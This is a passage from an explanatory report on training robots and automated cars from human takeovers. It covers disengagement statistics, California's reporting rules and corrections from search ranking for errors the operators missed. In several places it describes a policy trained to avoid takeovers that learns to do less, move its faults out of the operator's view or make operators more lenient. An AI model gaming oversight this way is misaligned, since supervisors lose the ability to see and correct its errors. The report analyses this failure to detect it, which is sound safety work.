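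The intervention rates also depend on one operator, who knew which method was running. The fixed rule for taking over limits leniency, but the operator still has to judge when a hand is "about to" leave its workspace. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor learns this operator's threshold and may need adjusting for a more or less cautious operator. Each method was trained only once per task.

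### A test that could detect the failure

A direct test would train two copies of the dishwasher arm from the same starting policy, one with a penalty for takeovers and the other on task outcomes alone. Both would have the same operators and the same display. Afterward, both would load dishes with nobody allowed to take over, while an extra camera covered the places the operators' display missed during training. Inspectors who didn't know which copy they were watching would count the dishes placed and the faults per dish.

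If takeovers had fallen during training with the penalty, a comparison of that copy with the original policy would help to explain why:

| Explanation | Dishes placed | Faults visible to operators | Faults only the extra camera shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot works better | Same or more | Fewer | Same or fewer |
| The robot does less | Fewer | Same or fewer | Same or fewer |
| Errors moved out of view | Same or more | Fewer | More |
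| The operators became more lenient | Same | Same | Same |

Several of these could happen at once, so the counts matter more than the labels. The copy trained on outcomes is a control. If its hidden faults rose as much, the takeover penalty would not be the cause. The inspectors would need to check about 430 dishes per copy, which would take eleven loads of forty, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in hidden faults from 5% to 10% of dishes.

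To find out why operators became lenient, the researchers could also show them recordings of the same faults before and after training, and ask them to press a button when they would take over. If operators of both copies pressed it less often after training, fatigue or habit would be enough to explain the change. If only operators of the copy with the takeover penalty did, that copy's behavior probably influenced them. Each copy would need its own group of operators, large enough to average out differences in how readily people take over.

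## Driver disengagements as training data and as a safety measure

The longest record of people supervising robots comes from automated driving. In the year to November 2025, companies with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles on California's public roads, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). A disengagement is a handover of control from the system to a human driver. Engineers have trained vehicles to avoid disengagements, and companies, regulators and campaigners have used the distance between them as a sign of safety. Both uses count a mile without driver intervention as a good mile.

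### A car that learned from its safety driver

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-meter stretch of private road. The car steered using a single camera. When it left the lane and could not recover, the safety driver took control, which ended the episode. The driver then returned the car to the center of the lane while the software trained for about 25 seconds.

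The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, so an episode's total reward was the distance covered before the driver intervened. A stationary car received no reward, which ruled out the idling that RLIF allows.

| Policy | Training | Takeovers on the 250 m road |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 1 |
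| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 0 |

These are each policy's best results, on the road where the car had trained and at no more than 10 km/h. They show that takeovers alone can teach a car to stay in its lane, which was new at the time, but they don't show that it could drive anywhere else.

The car also learned only from takeovers that followed its actions almost at once. Kendall and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, much lower than RLIF's 0.99. At ten decisions a second, a reward two seconds away counts for 12% of its value, and one ten seconds away counts for almost nothing. This is enough to learn to keep to a lane, but not to learn that the car chose the wrong lane well before a junction.

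The safety driver could "undo" an episode that had ended for a reason other than bad driving, usually because someone else wanted to use the road. The software then restored the policy to its earlier state. Without this option, training would have treated these interruptions as steering errors.

Kendall and colleagues foresaw that their reward might lead a car to avoid difficult maneuvers, such as right turns in the UK, and that the training signal would weaken as the car improved and takeovers became rarer.

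### A sidewalk robot that predicts disengagements

Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, used the same signal differently. A person with a remote control followed a small wheeled robot and disengaged it when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. A neural network then learned to predict these disengagements. Given the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering actions, it estimates the probability that the robot will be disengaged at each of the next H steps. The robot picks the plan with the lowest cost,

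$$
C = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \left( \hat d_{t+h} + \alpha\,\lVert a_{t+h} - g \rVert^2 \right)
$$

where d̂ is the predicted probability, a the steering action, g the direction the robot should head in and α the weight given to that direction. It carries out the first action and plans again.

In training, every step after a disengagement also counts as disengaged, so an early takeover carries a larger penalty than a late one. In a ten-step plan, a takeover that is certain to happen at the fourth step carries a penalty of 7, and one at the ninth carries a penalty of 2.

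LaND handles the absence of intervention more carefully than EIL does. It labels a step without an intervention "no disengagement," which is true whatever the person was thinking. It assumes approval only during planning, when the robot treats the path least likely to lead to a takeover as the best one.

Kahn and colleagues say that a robot that learns to avoid disengagements will perform the desired task, but the lunar lander that never landed is a counterexample. Their robot was less prone to this problem because it chose only its heading, so it couldn't avoid a takeover by standing still. The test routes had no junctions, so they set α to zero, which left avoiding disengagements as the robot's only goal.

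LaND's training data covered 17.4 kilometers and included 1,926 disengagements. On 2.3 kilometers of new sidewalk, LaND averaged 87.5 meters between disengagements, compared with 13.4 meters for behavior cloning and 2.0 meters for a version of Kendall and colleagues' method.

The last comparison isn't a fair test of the original method. Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild it without the original code. They replaced its reward for speed with −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, and trained it on a fixed dataset, whereas Kendall's car had learned from its own driving as it drove. The advantage over behavior cloning is more convincing, since both methods learned from the same data.

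In another test, the robot drove 1.3 kilometers of new sidewalk, trained on that data and drove the same stretch again. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101 to 218 meters. That is a drop from about 13 disengagements to 6, which could partly be chance.

### How thin the signal becomes on the road

Kahn and colleagues argue that developers already collect disengagement data during testing, so training on it requires no extra data collection. But disengagements can be much rarer in vehicle testing than in the sidewalk robot's data, which contained one every 9 meters. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reports that Nuro, a developer of automated vehicles, recorded 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles of California testing in 2025, or one every 646 miles.

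At an average of 30 miles per hour, 646 miles take 21.5 hours, or about 775,000 steps at ten steps a second. EIL would label 15 of those steps bad and the rest good. If just one step in 10,000 were bad and the safety driver let it pass, EIL would label about 77 bad steps good, five times as many as it labeled bad. LaND draws half of each training batch from sequences that end in a disengagement, which keeps these rare events from having too little influence on training, but it can't add disengagements that the driver didn't make.

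California's records show how companies, drivers and regulators have decided what counts as a takeover. They don't show which companies train on takeovers, because neither the state's old disengagement rule nor its new reporting form requires companies to report that.

### What California counted

From 2014, companies testing automated vehicles in California had to report their disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined two main kinds, one in which the technology detected its own failure and one in which "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take immediate manual control.

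Under this definition, a disengagement was not reportable if the driver took over because the car was slow to move at a green light. The company prepared the report, so it decided afterward whether safety had required each takeover. The statistics therefore depended on the driver's judgment about when to take over and the company's judgment about which takeovers to count.

The California DMV has described its old disengagement reporting rule inconsistently. Its February 2026 announcement refers to drivers taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern." Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the replacement rules, says the old rule covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. That reading is much broader than the legal text, and a company that followed it would have reported more disengagements than one that followed the text to the letter.

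The route also strongly affects the figures. Suppose a car needs one takeover every 5,000 miles on freeways and one every 500 miles in cities. It averages about 2,630 miles per disengagement if 90% of its miles are on freeways, but about 550 if 90% are in cities. The purpose of the test also matters, because a company that sends its cars to construction sites to find faults can expect more disengagements per mile.

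The DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies, but people use them that way. Consumer Watchdog questioned a robotaxi that Nuro planned with Uber and Lucid, noting that Nuro's disengagements rose from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025 although it drove fewer miles. Its distance per disengagement fell from about 2,040 miles to 646. Comparing one company's figures across years is fairer than comparing companies, and the change is far too large to be chance. But new routes, a new vehicle or more cautious drivers could explain it as easily as worse software.

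### Why the rules changed in 2026

The California DMV first planned to expand disengagement reporting. *Express Terms* (2026), its January draft of the new testing rules, still shows the wording it later deleted, which would have required monthly reports and counted any deactivation that the test driver judged appropriate. Companies would no longer have decided which takeovers were necessary for safety.

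California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that commenters objected to burdensome "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations" and proposed reporting system failures instead. The DMV agreed, and its final explanation is that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights." California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of the new rules on April 28, 2026.

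| | Old rule | Deleted draft | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a test driver's takeover needed to count | Safety required it | The driver thought it appropriate | It responded to a system failure |
| Frequency of reports | Yearly | Monthly | Monthly |
| Location | Type of road | Coordinates | Coordinates |
| Can a simulation excuse a takeover? | Not mentioned | No | No |

The last column follows the January draft, under which the reporting duty begins 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect the day they were adopted, the duty began in late August 2026.

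A system failure is a malfunction that keeps the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including cases where its performance is "degraded or inhibited." It is unclear how far this definition extends to bad decisions by software working as designed. If a car misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver brakes, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The old rule would have counted that takeover because safety required the driver to intervene.

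Coordinates are an improvement because they show where failures cluster. But the monthly mileage reports give only totals for each vehicle, so outsiders can't work out a failure rate for a particular kind of road.

### Two companies with the same errors

Suppose two companies each test the same software for 100,000 miles on the same roads. Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. Company B tells them to wait until a collision looks imminent, much as Uber instructed its operators before the Tempe crash.

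| What would happen without a takeover | Occurrences | Takeovers at Company A | Takeovers at Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| A close call | 40 | 36 | 8 |
| An awkward but harmless moment | 200 | 154 | 3 |
| Total | 250 | 200 | 20 |

Company A averages 500 miles per takeover and Company B averages 5,000. If both leave out takeovers at harmless moments, as the old rule allowed, the figures rise to about 2,170 and 5,880 miles. If only Company B leaves them out, its figure is nearly 12 times Company A's. Company B looks better in every comparison, but only Company B had a collision, because one of its drivers waited too long to take over.

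This problem remains under the new rule because companies must report a failure in testing only when a driver takes over in response to it. If malfunctions prompt a quarter of the takeovers in each row, Company A reports about 50 and Company B about 5, which is still a tenfold difference.

The instructions would also affect training. Company A's miles without a disengagement include 4 close calls, while Company B's include 32. A method that labels uninterrupted driving as good would therefore train Company B's cars on eight times as many close calls labeled as good driving.

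### Replaying a takeover without the driver

Engineers use counterfactual replay to try to find out which takeovers were necessary. They load the recording into a simulator, remove the driver's inputs from the moment of the takeover, and let the car's software continue. They then check whether the car hits anything in the simulation.

After a real takeover, the recording shows how other people reacted to the human driver, so the simulator needs a model of how they would have reacted if the software had kept driving. A cyclist, for example, might have swerved out of the way or might not have noticed the car. Engineers can run the scene many times with different reactions and report how often it ends in a collision.

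Replaying the takeovers in a perfect simulator would settle much of the dispute between the two companies. It would show that 10 of Company A's 200 takeovers prevented collisions, as did 9 of Company B's 20. Adding Company B's one real collision brings each company's total to 10, which correctly shows that their software is equally likely to crash.

Simulation errors put the cautious company at a disadvantage, though. Suppose the simulator misses 10% of the collisions that takeovers prevented and wrongly predicts a collision in 2% of the other takeovers. Company A has 190 takeovers that prevented no collision, so about 4 false collisions are included in its estimated total of 12.8. Company B has only 11 such takeovers, and its estimated total is 9.3, including the real collision.

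Replay could also improve training by letting RLIF apply its full penalty to takeovers that prevented a collision and a smaller one to takeovers that were merely cautious. But a company could also use replay results to drop inconvenient events from its reports. The new rule prevents this by requiring companies to report failures "irrespective of the results of simulations."

Replay starts from a takeover, so it does not examine miles driven without one. It would reveal 36 of the 40 close calls at Company A but only 8 of the 40 at Company B, where the other 32 would remain in the log as ordinary driving. If Company B told its drivers to wait even longer before taking over, replay would reveal even fewer.

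Finding those close calls requires a measure that works whether or not the driver acts. California's new rules include one. Companies must report when the automated system brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 meters per second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. But this measure only captures dangers that the software detects. If a car passes too close to a cyclist it hasn't detected, it won't brake for them, so there is no braking event to report.

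### When the driver is a customer

Test drivers have instructions and an employer who can check whether they followed them. Ordinary owners also take over from automated systems, but they haven't been told to look for faults. They may take over because they want a smoother ride, are late for work or prefer a different parking space. They may also let the car continue just to see whether it can manage a roundabout.

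California's old reports excluded nearly all of this experience. They didn't cover vehicles operating under deployment permits or systems that a driver must supervise constantly, which are those below Level 3 on the standard scale of driving automation. The new rules include some customers with Level 3 systems, which can drive under certain conditions but may need a person to take over. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported in December 2025 that companies with deployment permits would file reports quarterly.

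These reports will contain little about individual takeovers. Under California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, makers of privately owned vehicles do not have to give the time, the place or the vehicle's identification number. The form lists nine causes, such as software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. These describe what went wrong with the car or around it, but not why the person chose to take over, which is the information a learning method would need.

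Suppose a customer takes over 52 times in 1,000 miles, but only two of those takeovers, about 4%, are because of an error. In the two-company example, 23% of Company A's takeovers prevented a collision or close call, compared with 85% of Company B's.

Training with RLIF on every customer takeover could teach the car that approaching home leads to a penalty. Many people would take over at the end of a trip to park in their own driveway, and RLIF would penalize the end of the automated drive each time.

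Kendall and colleagues' safety driver could have deleted such an episode. A manufacturer could instead ask customers why they took over, although people in a hurry would often skip the question. The control a customer used is another clue, since someone who brakes hard was probably alarmed, while someone who presses the accelerator may just think the car is too slow. Leaving out takeovers near the destination would remove many of the remaining misleading cases, but it would also discard real parking errors.

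None of this helps interpret the miles driven without a disengagement. Customers usually choose an automated system so that they can do less, and a customer who is curious about what it will do next has a reason to let a mistake continue.

### Takeovers compared with crashes

The case for counting disengagements is that they come early and in large numbers, from testing that companies have to do anyway. Nuro's 244 disengagements are enough to estimate how often its drivers took over to within about 13%. Crashes accumulate much more slowly. If Nuro had driven the same 157,561 miles without a crash, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its crash rate was below one per 52,500 miles. Deaths are far rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles on US roads. At that rate, we would expect about 0.1 deaths in all of California's 9 million test miles.

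Disengagements are therefore most useful for comparisons within one company, such as whether this month's software is better than last month's. The company could randomly assign the two versions to cars on the same routes, without telling the drivers which one they have, so that its instructions to drivers would affect both versions equally. A difference in takeovers could still reflect comfort as much as safety, and replay would help to separate the two.

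Crash counts have the advantage of not depending on when a driver decides to act. But they are also misleading during supervised testing, because the driver prevents crashes that the software would have caused. Company A recorded no crashes in 100,000 miles, although its software would have caused ten without the driver. Crash counts measure the software more directly once nobody is in the driver's seat, but a lack of intervention then provides no information.

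California's permit rules now partly reflect this. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company applying to deploy a Level 3 system to submit a year of system failures along with its collisions and hard braking. For a system that needs no human driver, the application must cover collisions, hard braking and immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to move it. It doesn't have to include system-failure reports, except that trucking companies relying on testing in other states must include them for those miles.

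Consumer Watchdog noted that Waymo's disengagement rate had improved in 2025. In *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Kelety (2026) reported on November 17 that the DMV had barred the company's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. Both findings can be true because disengagement reports cover only testing and are limited evidence of how a fleet performs once it carries passengers without a driver.

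## Correcting for missed errors with methods from search and recommendation

A drop in takeovers can mean that the robot improved or that its operator stopped watching, and the log alone doesn't show which. Search engines have a similar problem with clicks. If nobody clicks on the eighth result of a search, it may be irrelevant, or people may never have scrolled that far. Engineers who train search and recommendation systems on such data have developed ways to correct for what people didn't see, and some of these also work for takeovers.

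### Unclicked and unseen results

The simplest description of a click is the examination model:

$$
P(\text{click}) = P(\text{examined}) \times P(\text{relevant})
$$

Suppose people look at the first result 90% of the time and at the eighth 20% of the time. If each is relevant to half of the people searching, the first gets clicks in 45% of searches and the eighth in 10%, although they are equally good. The robot version is

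$$
P(\text{takeover}) = P(\text{watched}) \times P(\text{unacceptable})
$$

A click is usually a good sign and a takeover a bad one, but in both cases nothing happens if nobody is looking.

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes while they answered ten questions using Google. Before clicking on the first result, the students had looked at the second 57% of the time, the third 30% and the sixth only 4%. Attention dropped sharply around the sixth or seventh result, where the students usually had to start scrolling.

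Where the students looked doesn't fully explain their clicks, though. They looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked much more on the first. In a second phase, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some participants and had judges rate which was more relevant. When participants clicked on just one of the two, they chose the first result 34 times out of 36 if it was more relevant, but chose the second only 9 times out of 24 if that one was more relevant. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias. An operator who sees a tilted mug but doesn't intervene because they trust the arm shows the same bias, so a correction for robots should use the probability that an error leads to a takeover, which is 1 minus the miss rate. For simplicity, the examples below assume that an operator who is watching always takes over when there is an error.

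A person who clicks on the third search result but not the second has probably seen the second and passed it over, which suggests they preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges' ratings 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. Similarly, an operator who takes over must have been watching at that moment, so their silence just after handing back control is probably better evidence of approval than silence twenty minutes later.

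### Silence as weak evidence

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, describes a system that recommends television shows based on what people have watched. Someone who has never watched a show may dislike it, not know about it, or be busy when it is on. Even having the television tuned to a show is weak evidence that the viewer likes it, because the viewer might be asleep.

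They couldn't simply drop the unwatched shows, because the remaining data would contain almost nothing but positive examples. Instead, they gave every pair of viewer and show a preference p, which is 1 if the person watched any of it and 0 if not, and a confidence

$$
c = 1 + \alpha r
$$

where r is how many times the person watched the whole show. They found that α = 40 worked well. A show that someone never watched then counts as a dislike with a confidence of 1, and one they watched once counts as a like with a confidence of 41.

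A robot learner could do the reverse, giving each takeover a weight of 41 and each silent stretch a weight of 1. Suppose the dishwasher arm tilts a mug 100 times and the operator takes over once. With equal weights, tilting would be rated 99% acceptable. The new weights would lower that to 99/(99 + 41), or 71%. This is an improvement, but enough silent stretches would still outweigh a takeover, and there is no particular reason to use a weight tuned for television on a dishwasher arm. It would be better to base the weights on how likely the operator was to notice an error.

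### Dividing by the chance of being noticed

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, do this for clicks with inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a person examined the result. To score a new ranking, they add up

$$
\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clicked results}} \frac{\text{new rank}}{p}
$$

where n is the number of searches, p is the propensity at the position where the person originally saw the result, and a lower total is better. If people examine a position 20% of the time, each click there counts five times. On average this gives the right total, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. The formula doesn't need to know why people didn't click on the other results, because only clicked results enter it.

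The same calculation for takeovers looks like this:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches | 100 | 100 |
| Probability that the operator is watching | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Takeovers | 8 | 3 |
| Weight of each takeover | 1.25 | 3.33 |
| Estimated errors | 10 | 10 |

Takeovers fell by more than 60%, even though the robot didn't improve. If the operator also takes over needlessly in 5% of the acceptable stretches they watch, both estimates rise to 14.5. They are then too high, but they still correctly show no improvement.

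Training could use the same weights. RLIF's penalty of 1 per takeover would become 1.25 early and 3.33 late, so the average penalty per error would be 1 in both periods. Silent stretches need a lower weight. Of the 97 silent stretches in the late period, 27 were acceptable and watched, 63 were acceptable and unwatched, and 7 were missed errors. Weighting each by 27/97, or 0.28, makes them count as 27 in total, so the error rate is 3/(3 + 27), again 10%. But no weight can identify which seven stretches contain the missed errors, so a method that copies silent steps would still copy those errors, only less strongly.

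The estimate also becomes less reliable as the operator watches less. Suppose there are exactly 10 errors and the operator notices each one independently with probability p. The standard deviation of the estimate is then √(10(1 − p)/p):

| Probability of noticing | Weight of each takeover | Estimate, with standard deviation | Chance of no takeovers at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 10 ± 1.6 | Almost zero |
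| 0.3 | 3.3 | 10 ± 4.8 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 ± 9.5 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 ± 13.8 | 60% |

The late period would need about nine times as many stretches as the early one for an equally precise estimate. Real operators often miss several errors in a row, which makes the estimate vary even more.

A common remedy is clipping, which replaces any propensity below a chosen floor with the floor. Joachims and colleagues found that clipping helped when they had few clicks, and that overestimating small propensities did less harm than underestimating them. For a robot, the bias is dangerous because it makes the estimated number of errors too low. If the robot makes 10 errors and the operator notices 5% of them, a floor of 20% gives an average estimate of 2.5 errors. Clipping may be acceptable for training weights, but it makes a safety estimate too optimistic, especially when the operator is paying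 the least attention.

The weighting worked on a live search engine for scientific articles. To estimate the propensities, the researchers spent a week swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. Because the same result appeared in different positions, the change in its click rate showed how much less often people looked at lower results. In a comparison on live searches, the corrected ranking won 95 times and lost 60 times against one trained on raw clicks, with 102 ties.

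EIL, RLIF and HIL-SERL don't estimate how likely the operator was to notice an error, so they can't correct for missed errors by dividing by that probability. Sirius divides by a different probability, the share of each class of step in the log. This corrects for takeovers being rare but doesn't account for whether the operator was watching. The stop model by Poletti and colleagues comes closer because it allows for dangerous situations in which the operator doesn't stop the robot, but its caution setting doesn't change with the operator's attention over time.

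### Missing for a reason

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) studies a harder version of the problem, where the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself. People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so low ratings are missing more often than high ones.

They show how misleading the ratings that users choose to provide can be, using a set of film ratings that they had filled in completely so that the true errors were known. One set of predictions gave five stars to many films that deserved one. Another gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Measured only on the ratings that users would typically have provided, however, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, because users had rated so few of the one-star films that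 most of the first set's mistakes were not counted. Inverse-propensity weighting recovered the true figures.

Operators also miss some kinds of error more than others. Suppose they notice 90% of collisions but only 20% of scrapes, and training halves the collisions but doubles the scrapes:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 20 | 10 |
| Scrapes | 20 | 40 |
| Takeovers | 22 | 17 |
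| Estimate with one average propensity (0.55) | 40 | 31 |
| Estimate with a propensity for each kind | 40 | 50 |

Correcting for missed errors with a single average propensity (the chance that the operator notices an error) can make the robot look better when it has become worse. If the operator can never see a certain fault, its propensity is zero and no weight can recover it. Schnabel and colleagues exclude this case by explicitly assuming that every rating has some chance of being observed.

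Schnabel and colleagues also found that a small random sample can be enough to estimate the propensities. In a Yahoo dataset, people had rated songs of their own choosing, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten random songs each. The team used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how the chance of rating a song depended on the number of stars. Weighting by those estimates cut the squared prediction error on the remaining random ratings from 1.89 to 0.99. On a smaller dataset of coat ratings, where the team estimated propensities from descriptions of the customers and coats instead, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

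### Inaction as satisfaction

Inaction sometimes means that the person got what they wanted, though these corrections could suggest that it is mostly missing data. Search engineers used to treat an abandoned query, one with no click and no further search, as a sign of failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that someone who searches for the weather in New York can read the answer on the results page and leave.

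They drew random samples of abandoned queries from Google's logs and judged by hand whether a results page could have answered each one:

| Country | Phone searches | Computer searches |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper bounds, since the judges saw the query but not the person. They found that the actual results pages clearly or possibly answered about 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of the answerable computer queries.

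*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) asked people why they abandoned searches, in some cases at the moment they did so. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Operators probably stay silent for similarly mixed reasons. Giving all silence zero weight would discard real approval, while counting all of it as approval would include times when someone had called the operator away.

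### When the log fits more than one explanation

Inverse-propensity weighting requires an estimate of the propensity, which here is the probability that the operator is paying attention. Takeovers alone aren't enough to estimate it, because a 3% takeover rate fits 30% attention and a 10% error rate as well as it fits 60% attention and a 5% error rate. Similarly, in MILE, takeovers alone aren't enough to distinguish the value gap from the effort of intervening.

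Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove a similar result for a model popular in industry. The model adds a score for a result's position to a score for its relevance and converts the sum into a click probability. If each result only ever appears in one position, raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the click probability unchanged. More data of the same kind doesn't help separate the scores, but showing some results in more than one position does, provided that these shared results link all the positions together. Similar results in different positions can also be enough if the model computes relevance from features, such as how well a result's words match the query.

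Robot training tends to produce the difficult case, in which the early policy runs only while the operator is alert and the late policy runs only while the operator is complacent. Researchers could separate the effect of the policy from that of the operator by using the early policy again in a few randomly chosen runs late in training, without telling the operator. If it now causes 3 takeovers per 100 stretches instead of 8, the operator's detection has fallen to three-eighths of its earlier level. A new policy that also causes 3 is then no better than the old one. The test gives only the ratio of late to early detection, but that is enough to compare the policies. The old policy's errors might make the operator more alert, so the runs would have to be short.

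Even with such swaps, the corrections can be wrong if the attention model omits an important factor. Hager and colleagues show that the resulting bias grows when the omitted factor also influenced where results appeared. For example, an operator may watch more closely when the arm holds a wine glass than when it holds a plate. If the attention model ignores what the arm is holding, it will overestimate the errors with glasses and underestimate those with plates.

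### Mixed results on Baidu's logs

Most tests of these methods use simulated clicks. The Chinese search engine Baidu made a better test possible by releasing logs of more than 1.2 billion search sessions, along with expert relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) uses part of the logs to compare standard corrections with uncorrected training.

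Position clearly mattered, since four ways of estimating its effect gave similar answers. The corrections made clicks easier to predict but did not consistently improve the rankings as judged by the experts. The table shows results for language models trained from scratch. The score is higher when relevant results are near the top, and a random order scores about 6.69.

| What the model learns to predict | No correction | Inverse-propensity weighting | Another correction |
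|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| Clicks across the whole list | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

Hager and colleagues found that inverse-propensity weighting made both kinds of model worse, and one did worse than a random order. An old keyword-matching formula beat every ranking model they trained on clicks. They suggest this may be because people's behavior is more complicated than the examination model, because Baidu's existing ranking was already hard to improve on, or because the experts and the people searching value different results. They tested only corrections for position, on one search engine, so the result doesn't show that such corrections fail everywhere.

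The most useful warning for robotics is that a model can predict clicks well without ranking results well. Similarly, a model of the operator's attention could predict takeovers better without improving how the robot loads dishes, so someone still has to inspect the dishes.

Later work on the same logs is more encouraging but doesn't settle the question. *RewardRank* (2025), which learns from whether a list of results received any clicks, scored 8.42, against 8.23 for the best uncorrected method in its comparison and 7.88 for the better version of inverse-propensity weighting. Most of the available gain therefore didn't come from correcting for position. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) reports that its correction works on Baidu's data, but that many existing ones fail when the search engine that collected the clicks was already good.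 As of January 2026, *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) still describes limitations that hinder practical use.

Niu, Yan and Wen (2025) let the propensity depend on who is searching instead of assuming an average user (*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*). They report that this works on one real dataset and two partly simulated ones. The equivalent in robot learning would be a separate miss rate for each operator.

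### Where a robot differs from a results page

A search engine can swap two results with little harm, since the person may only waste a few seconds on a worse page. A robot can't swap a good movement for a bad one as freely, because the bad one might break a glass or hurt someone.

Takeovers also change what happens next, which the examination model doesn't account for. Suppose a bad grip always leads to a dropped plate unless the operator intervenes, and the operator notices each error with probability 0.5. In 100 runs with a bad grip, the operator catches 50 of the grips. The other 50 runs go on to the drop, and the operator catches 25 of those by taking over as the plate slips. Dividing 25 by 0.5 gives 50, the number of drops that began, but the robot would have dropped all 100 plates on its own. Dividing again by 0.5, the probability that a run got past the first error, gives 100. With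 five such errors in a row, the operator would take over at the fifth in only 1 run out of 32, so each of those takeovers would need a weight of 32.

Being correct on average is also less useful when a single error can be grave. If a dangerous fault happens once and the operator has a 30% chance of noticing it, the estimated number of faults is zero 70% of the time and 3.3 the rest of the time. The estimate is unbiased, but an estimate of zero doesn't show that the robot is safe to run around children.

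### Reviewing silent stretches at random

Engineers can randomly choose which recordings people review, rather than randomizing the robot's actions. Suppose the late period has 1,000 stretches, with 30 justified takeovers and 970 silent stretches, of which 70 contain missed errors. A reviewer watches 200 randomly chosen silent stretches and finds 14 errors. Each reviewed stretch represents 970/200, or 4.85, silent stretches, so the estimate is 68 missed errors, give or take about 30. Adding the 30 takeovers gives an estimated total of 98 errors, of which the operator caught 31%. At 20 seconds a stretch, the review takes a little over an hour.

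This is also inverse-propensity weighting, but the reviewers chose the probability that a stretch is reviewed, so they don't have to guess how attentive the operator was. They can also sample some kinds of stretches at a higher rate. If a gaze record shows that the operator was looking away in 600 of the 970 stretches, the reviewers could watch 150 of those and 50 of the other 370, and count each error as 4 in the first group and 7.4 in the second. EIL could then replace the "good" label on each bad stretch they found and give that stretch the same weight as its error.

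A review can also supply a propensity for each kind of error, using the formula that Schnabel and colleagues applied to songs:

$$
P(\text{takeover} \mid \text{scrape}) = \frac{P(\text{scrape} \mid \text{takeover})\,P(\text{takeover})}{P(\text{scrape})}
$$

If operators take over in 3% of stretches and a third of those takeovers are for scrapes, they notice scrapes in 1% of stretches. If the review shows that scrapes occur in 5% of all stretches, operators notice 20% of scrapes.

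Instead of shuffling, an on-site inspector could also attend randomly chosen sessions, or engineers could look for natural variation, such as the same policy running under different operators. Hager and colleagues used natural variation in Baidu results that had appeared in several positions, but they caution that it probably came from the search engine's own choices. A supervisor who assigns the most attentive operators to the most difficult loads would cause the same problem.

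Random review still depends on what the cameras recorded and on the reviewer's attention. Mixing in clips from just before known takeovers would measure how much reviewers miss, much as planted errors do for operators. The main difficulty is finding rare faults. A fault in one stretch out of 10,000 would have about a 2% chance of appearing in a random sample of 200. If the sample contained no such fault, reviewers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault affects fewer than about 1.5% of silent stretches.
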